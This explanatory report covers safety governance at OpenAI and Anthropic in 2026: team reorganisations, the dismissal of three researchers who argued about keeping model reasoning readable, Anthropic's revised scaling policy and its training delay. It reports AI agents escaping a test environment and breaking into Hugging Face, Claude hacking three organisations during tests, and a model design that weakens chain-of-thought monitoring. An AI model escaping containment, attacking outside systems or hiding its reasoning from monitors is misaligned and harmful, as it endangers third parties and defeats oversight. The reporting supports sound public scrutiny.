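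On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety with research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

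Other people with safety or ethics jobs left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. But OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer that summer as it prepared to go public, and Axios attributed the changes mainly to strategy. Because so many executives were leaving, the timing alone is poor evidence that people left over safety.

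The timing was awkward in any case, because an interim head of safety and a vice-president new to her post had to deal with the most serious of that summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

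OpenAI's Preparedness team, set up in late 2023, assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. The company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, originally covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The team's leadership changed often, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led Facebook's Responsible AI team. Quiñonero stepped down in spring 2025 and became, in his own words, "an intern" on a healthcare project.

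A spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Some measured capabilities, for example, while others built safeguards. OpenAI had also put all safety governance under a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders served one-year terms.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the story and included a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article on 18 August.

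Both sides accept that senior staff inside existing teams are responsible for particular risks, including biological and cyber risks. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had a complete view of the risks, and OpenAI in effect replied that Jain did.

Part of the disagreement may be about the word "team". According to OpenAI, several teams had shared the work since at least April 2025, so the change in July 2026 may have been smaller than "disbanded" suggests. But that history also makes the denial less reassuring, because a company can keep the name Preparedness for people in different groups with different priorities. It would help to know whether Preparedness has its own head below Jain, what staff and budget it controls, and who combines the separate findings into one judgement about a new model. OpenAI's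 statement named only Jain, who is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work.

### The argument about readable reasoning

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers. Press reports named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all of whom worked on safety or alignment. For months they had argued inside the company about whether people would still be able to follow future models' reasoning.

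Since 2024 OpenAI's reasoning models have written out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps and sometimes catch a model planning something harmful. Investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack from the agents' chains of thought. The written steps may not match everything that happens inside the model, but safety researchers have few practical alternatives to reading them.

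OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, made the method less useful. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a likely partial cause, a design called recurrent depth. A conventional language model passes information through its layers once for each token, or piece of text, that it writes. A model with recurrent depth sends information back through some layers before it writes anything. If the design works well, a 100-layer model that uses its layers twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model, and it needs less memory. Such a model also does more of its reasoning without producing text that people can read.

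OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that the model's chain of thought had become substantially harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said he shared the concern but argued that OpenAI had not gone far in this direction. He wrote that the depth of computation behind each of Astra's tokens was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His critics were more worried about later models that might loop many more times.

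Korbak had worked to find the cause of the fall in Astra-class models. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning was hidden. Wang helped lead the programme that wrote safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research could keep up.

### The leak investigation and the dismissals

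Their work involved frequent contact with people outside OpenAI. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, by Wall Street Journal reporters in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of how that contact became a reason for dismissal.

In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal against designs that would hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised the two to discuss it.

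OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was METR's main technical contact. He told colleagues he was worried that METR would get too little access, while Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak talked to him through OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

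On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra's new design. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had sent him Signal messages set to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denied giving The Information any confidential information.

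Over the following days, OpenAI broadened its public explanation but added little detail. In its first statement, carried by The Standard, it accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later said that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 9 October, its research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. In the same note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI did not identify the information in any of these statements.

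The researchers said that OpenAI had given each of them a different reason in person. Korbak's was the way he had communicated with METR, although he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni's was that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang's was that she had opened an executive's email. Wang replied that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

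OpenAI then told the Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access itself. Perhaps it objected to something she did afterwards, but she said she had not shared the message with anyone.

### The researchers' letter

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. If conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, they argued, nobody at OpenAI would know what was allowed.

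They denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The letter asked OpenAI to do three things:

- keep its September promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it;
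- preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models;
- let its safety staff go on working openly with outside researchers.

It also asked for clear rules on such contact. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, but thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have claimed to agree whether or not it did. Written rules that clearly allowed staff to talk to evaluators would be a stronger signal, because they would make it harder for OpenAI to punish such conversations later.

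### What remains unproved

The public still does not know whether any of the three disclosed a company secret, or whether OpenAI fired them for what they had argued.

OpenAI's account has some support. The company had tolerated blunt public criticism from the same people weeks earlier. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for pacing, so Wang's support for it alone probably doesn't explain her dismissal. Secrecy about model designs is also normal. When Anthropic gave METR's staff broad access to its systems that autumn, it told its employees not to share model architectures with them. A company that suspects a leak also has reason to worry about disappearing messages on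 an app it has not approved, though Korbak called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

But the investigation began with a leak to the press, and OpenAI's public statements did not accuse the three of that leak. OpenAI said it generally kept employment matters private. That is a good reason to tell the public little, but the company could still have told the researchers privately, in writing, what they had done wrong, and they say it never did.

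Both accounts may be partly true, as with Margaret Mitchell's dismissal at Google. Wang wrote that the three were not the first people to leave OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that the company reportedly fired two Superalignment researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner has said he was really fired for taking a security concern to the board.

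Records of the contacts with METR and Greenblatt could answer part of the question. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them.

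OpenAI kept working with METR, although one of the researchers' fears had been that it would stop. In November, METR became one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. However, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints about the assessors' limited access to staff.

Korbak also said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is an interested party, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure of following it unless they avoid outside evaluators altogether.

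### David Robinson's resignation

After the dismissals, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned from the safety systems organisation. He explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Mint quotes much of his argument.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without the care he believed its technology needed. He thought this happened because people who had succeeded by being extremely confident assumed they could solve problems as they arose. He wanted AI companies to make more use of safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted researchers to find ways to make sure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

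OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring to notice bad behaviour earlier in training, and would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Its recent cancellation of the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra gave that last claim some support. But the reply was mostly about safeguards and pauses, and did little to address Robinson's complaint about the attitude of the people who decide when to use them.

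His essay is one former employee's opinion, and a judgement about culture is hard to verify. But few people were better placed to compare OpenAI's public account of its safety work with the work itself. California's attorney general made a similar allegation about the company's culture when he sued it in November. OpenAI disputes the allegation.

Astra's system card was more than advertising, because OpenAI let its staff publish the awkward finding that people could monitor Astra less well than earlier models. But the company published the finding with the model's release, which was too late to affect the design, though it could still inform customers and critics.

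### Separate teams and dispersed staff

Since 2024 OpenAI has given much the same reason for moving its safety staff. When it closed Superalignment, it said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". The dispute over Astra provides one of the better arguments for this integration. A company chooses recurrent depth before it trains the model. Testers who receive the finished model can measure the damage to monitoring, but by then the company has already paid for the training. A safety researcher who works with the designers can object earlier, but needs to see the designs, which OpenAI guards closely and might not show to a separate team.

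Spreading the work also lets a company put far more people on it. Brockman said that OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers to security work after the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. No plausible safety team would be that large. These engineers can fix the problems managers assign them, but it isn't their job to judge whether those are the right problems.

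OpenAI has broken up other kinds of teams too. In November 2026 it moved the staff of its separate robotics team into research and product groups, saying that its general-purpose models could now handle robotics tasks (Ryan, *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*). This makes it less likely that hostility to safety explains every reorganisation. Still, managers will notice if the robotics work suffers, but they may miss a decline in safety work, because a launch may go more smoothly if nobody asks an awkward question about a model's safety.

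The main thing a separate safety team can offer is independence. In the argument over METR's access, Korbak wanted outsiders to see more, and Glaese wanted to protect the company's designs. Both aims were legitimate, but Glaese was responsible for research as well as safety, so she had to weigh the safety teams' wishes against the interests of her other staff. A head of safety with no research duties might have reached the same decision, but the safety staff would have had someone whose only job was to argue their side.

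A separate team can also assess all the risks together. Suppose a dangerous attack requires a model to escape its test environment, then break into another company's computers, then avoid detection. In this invented example, the old model's chances of success at each step, given success at the one before, are 10%, 20% and 20%, so the chance of a complete attack is 0.4%. A new model doubles the chances to 20%, 40% and 40%. Specialists in three different teams would each report a doubling, and each might find it tolerable, but the chance of a complete attack has risen eightfold, to 3.2%. The Hugging Face attack, a real case, did combine an escape with hacking. Someone has to calculate the combined risk, and at OpenAI it could be Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, provided they have the time and staff to do more than collect the specialists' reports.

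The third advantage is that outsiders can see a separate team and hear from its leader. When Leike resigned, journalists knew which team he led and what OpenAI had promised it. A researcher inside a product group has no such public role, and may have to choose between arguing with a manager and privately messaging an outsider.

Separating a safety team from product work does not guarantee that it gets what it needs, since OpenAI managers still refused Superalignment's requests for chips. Employees who work close to the product may also be unable to make the company act. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

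A company can combine the two arrangements, as Microsoft does with its embedded champions and central office. Safety researchers can work beside model designers, while a small central group writes the overall assessment and reports to someone not responsible for the launch. OpenAI already has most of the parts, including risk leaders in its research teams, a head of safety, a staff committee and a board committee. Much would then depend on whether Jain could take a disagreement with Glaese to the board committee without Glaese's permission and without losing her job.

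## Anthropic: a company whose reputation rests on safety

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were known for more than their safety and ethics teams. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has presented safety as its reason for existing since its seven co-founders started it in 2021. Its reputation therefore depends on what the whole company trains, sells and lobbies for, and no single team is responsible for all of that.

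### Safety as the founding claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained the reasoning in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, so a careful company could reduce the total risk by publishing safety techniques for others to adopt and setting an example that competitors had to match. He called this a "race to the top". He admitted that it works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

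Recruitment is central to the theory. Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic had recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the practice, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Jan Leike joined Anthropic soon after he left OpenAI. Amodei wrote that customers have a similar effect only "sometimes".

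This is the chief executive's own account, and applicants have a reason to tell him what he hopes to hear. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz liked the idea but worried that candidates might cite a practice mainly to show they would fit in.

Because Anthropic's reputation rests on safety, arguments about the company tend to cover everything it does. In autumn 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, listed conduct that he thought contradicted the company's image, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied with counterexamples, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to the model Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for a Californian safety law. Mowshowitz, who reproduces Amodei's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted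 that Anthropic had given up a lot by making these choices, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them.

### What the scaling officer can decide

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It covers only catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a staff member called the responsible scaling officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and makes sure the work has enough resources.

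Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on the company's models and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the scaling officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The officer comes much closer to having the power to stop a release than Google's Ethical AI team or OpenAI's Superalignment team did. But the policy's governance rules don't cover disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, specify who appoints the officer, or give the officer special protection from dismissal.

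In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who would be awkward to dismiss. An officer without that standing might find the same formal powers harder to use, just as Leike found it harder to get chips once Sutskever had gone.

Other employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not work under the officer. Complaints about the officer also go to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation if they report breaches, and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These rules would have addressed some of the complaints at OpenAI, though it would take a dispute to show how well they work.

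The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below, usually receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models create similar risks anyway, both must approve the report. This gives them a veto over the argument most open to abuse, although the executives apparently decide initially whether a report relies on it.

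The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. The people the policy restrains can therefore propose loosening it. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One of the April revisions let the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped giving the complete Risk Report to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead.

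Anthropic has sometimes disclosed its failures to follow the policy. In October 2024 it said that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. To address the lateness, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. That explanation is plausible, but the change also made the policy easier to follow.

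### The Trust, the board and the founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. Its main power is to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, which it can do because it holds a special share called Class T.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade the directors it appoints to do so, or replace them with others who would. The Trust's board majority can also depend on filling all of its seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the LessWrong user loops (2026) counted seven board seats, four of them for the Trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, so the Trust's directors and the others were split three to three, and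 the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its prospectus gave the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through Founder LLC, a company in which each continuing founder has one vote. Those matters include electing the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders can therefore outvote public investors on almost everything, so they have less reason to fear shareholders whether they delay a profitable model or hurry its release.

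The board now has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members when Anthropic filed for the listing as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust chose both as directors. Neither built a career in AI safety, and a global health specialist chairs the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

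It is harder to establish who can overrule the Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes terms under which a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* objected that outsiders could not assess this "failsafe" because Anthropic had not published the thresholds. Those terms predate the listing. Mowshowitz concluded from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

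If he is right, the Trust is strongest when the founders or the staff agree with it. The trustees would have to consider the risk of a staff rebellion like the one that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI, whatever powers their share gives them.

### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Until 2026, the policy's central promise was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the safeguards for that level were not ready. The promise did not depend on what any competitor did.

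Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its own safety goals and grades its progress, but it calls them public goals, not "hard commitments". It still promises to delay a model in some situations, which depend on its competitors:

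| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such a model, or close to one, have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
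| A competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is level or close behind | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last situation seems the most likely. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

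The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model meets this high bar if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's own contribution seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If a year's work normally makes training nine times as effective, doubling the pace would fit two such years into one and make training 81 times as effective (9 × 9). In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This measure is narrower, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has passed the bar, but the company may not be far below it.

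Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they had not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet passing did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly and were more interested in competition than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards were more than any single company could implement. The research organisation RAND had reported that security good enough to stop the most capable states was not currently possible. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

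These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He also criticised a separate compliance framework that Anthropic had written for regulators, because nothing in it was binding on the models the company uses internally. In June 2026, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* described a slowdown pledge that depended on every competitor as one "that never has to be kept".

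Anthropic's argument is reasonable if a less careful company would take its place. But almost any company can make the same argument about almost any model, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before finding out what it would have to give up to keep it. Outsiders also lost a signal that was credible because keeping the promise could require sacrifices.

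On the other hand, Anthropic publicly admitted what it was no longer willing to guarantee. A company that had privately decided it could not keep such a promise might have left it on the website, which would have been decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. Some of the softer goals have also produced results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. The goal had been to match everything found by the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws.

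### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, 15 days before version 3.0 took effect. In a letter to colleagues that he posted on X, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the company and in society. He also listed work he was proud of, including defences that Anthropic had put into use against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and said he might study poetry.

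Sharma's letter is weaker evidence about Anthropic than Leike's posts were about OpenAI. Sharma wrote that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he did not name a decision, a refused request or an executive. He also did not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the timing of his departure doesn't show that he left because of the policy's revision.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in early September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. With the company's stock-market listing only weeks away, that probably cost him a great deal of money. Leaving then is good evidence that he was sincere, since someone who wanted only attention could have waited for the shares, but it is not evidence that he was right about the danger or that Anthropic had treated its safety staff badly. Amodei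 also takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but he and Coxon reached opposite conclusions about whether to keep building the technology.

### The suspensions after July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Staff had found the cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In a letter to Congress, the company attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals in the model. According to Mowshowitz's account of Calvin's criticisms, the company later backed away from this explanation.

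Anthropic then halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills. For several weeks, it also paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at practice tasks. It described both steps in a post on 31 August.

Anthropic's suspensions were mainly a response to damage already done. A company with no special concern for safety would also have had strong reasons to stop tests that had led to break-ins, since another break-in could bring lawsuits and frighten customers. Halting the evaluations was therefore weak evidence of concern for safety. It also had a safety drawback, because the same tests show how dangerous a model is. The pause in training is slightly better evidence, because it slowed work on Anthropic's own models and outsiders could not easily have noticed if the company had carried on.

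The review that uncovered the incidents may be the most informative part of the episode, because Anthropic chose to search 141,000 records for failures it didn't yet know about. However, OpenAI had announced its models' attack on Hugging Face nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, which gave every large developer a reason to check.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, giving up features they would otherwise have built. But business customers pay for reliable, secure and private software, and a company preparing to sell shares would want to offer it. The transfer was therefore partly a repair and partly an ordinary investment in the product, which makes it only weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

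### The training delay of November 2026

A later set of transfers affected the race between companies more directly. By the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These people had been making Claude more capable, so a company that cared only about winning would have been especially reluctant to move them.

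On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

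If Amodei's account is accurate, the delay comes closest of these acts to being a costly signal. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require it, and competitors had not promised to wait. But the delay came only months after the break-ins, when lawmakers and the public were paying close attention, so it probably also helped repair the company's reputation.

Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, and that the company alone would decide when its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a training delay of more than a month, which it listed as a business risk. The company is unlikely to have invented the delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties.

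Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise can't be attributed to the essay alone, or taken as proof that investors rewarded the company for its caution, because index funds had to buy the stock that day as it joined a set of widely followed indexes. A day's trading also doesn't measure the main drawback of the delay, which is that a competitor might get ahead in the meantime.

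Outside evaluators could check part of the claim. Anthropic has begun to give some of them access similar to an employee's, and METR has already reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. An evaluator with that access could see when training began and what had improved since November. Amodei said the delay would continue past January if the company was not satisfied with its progress, and a second postponement would hurt the company more than the first.

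## When safety staff delayed, changed or failed to stop a release

Most well-documented release delays resemble Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei announced himself. In these cases, the company published the decision, and its executives either made it or could have refused it.

Safety staff stop a release when their refusal blocks it even though executives want to launch. If the executives could have launched anyway, they chose to follow the staff's advice. Users are equally safe that day in both cases, but executives who only have to listen to safety staff can overrule them in the next dispute.

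### History: decisions from 2019 to 2024

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model nine months later, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

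Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between the model and what the public could already use had narrowed. The company's leaders chose to wait, so the case doesn't show whether their staff could have forced a delay.

OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Part of that time was a safety delay, but some of it would have gone into any serious product, since customers also dislike a model that invents facts.

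Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India that used an early GPT-4, without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times about the test in 2024. He also said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it heard that Bing was behaving strangely. Microsoft first denied using the model in India, then confirmed that it had done so and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

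In 2025, the journalist Keach Hagey reported another dispute about the board. By her account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, but it suggests that someone could easily avoid a review by telling colleagues it wasn't required.

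OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, four days before Jan Leike publicly criticized the company's priorities. That July, the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the Preparedness team confirmed that the tests had taken about a week. He thought they were sufficient but said the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The complaint was that there would have been almost no time to act if the tests had found a reason to stop the release, though nobody in the article claimed that they had.

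### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, less than two weeks after it dissolved its Superalignment team. Altman led the committee with three other directors, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). OpenAI also appointed technical staff to the committee, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. The committee's first task was to review the company's safeguards over 90 days and then give the board its recommendations.

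That September the committee became an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left, and none of its listed members were employees. This made the committee more independent of management but removed the people who knew the models best. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, together with the full board, the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Company leaders would brief it on the tests for major releases, and it would have regular contact with safety and security staff.

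OpenAI's safety staff have less authority than its directors, who can stop a release. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the staff's Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of directors oversees their decision.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the OpenAI nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, but both agreed not to on terms that included a commitment from OpenAI to keep the committee's authority in place.

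The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains four main protections:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security, backed by a contract between the two.
- It can demand safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company but may attend all of that company's board meetings and must receive the information its directors get.
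- When the committee or the for-profit board decides a safety question, its members must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI must also notify California before materially changing the committee's authority. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute about the agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments.

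The second protection extends beyond the risks in the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework covers only the risks its writers foresaw, and this one is mainly about catastrophe. The committee could also hold back a chatbot because it might harm users' mental health, which Kolter named as one of his concerns in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

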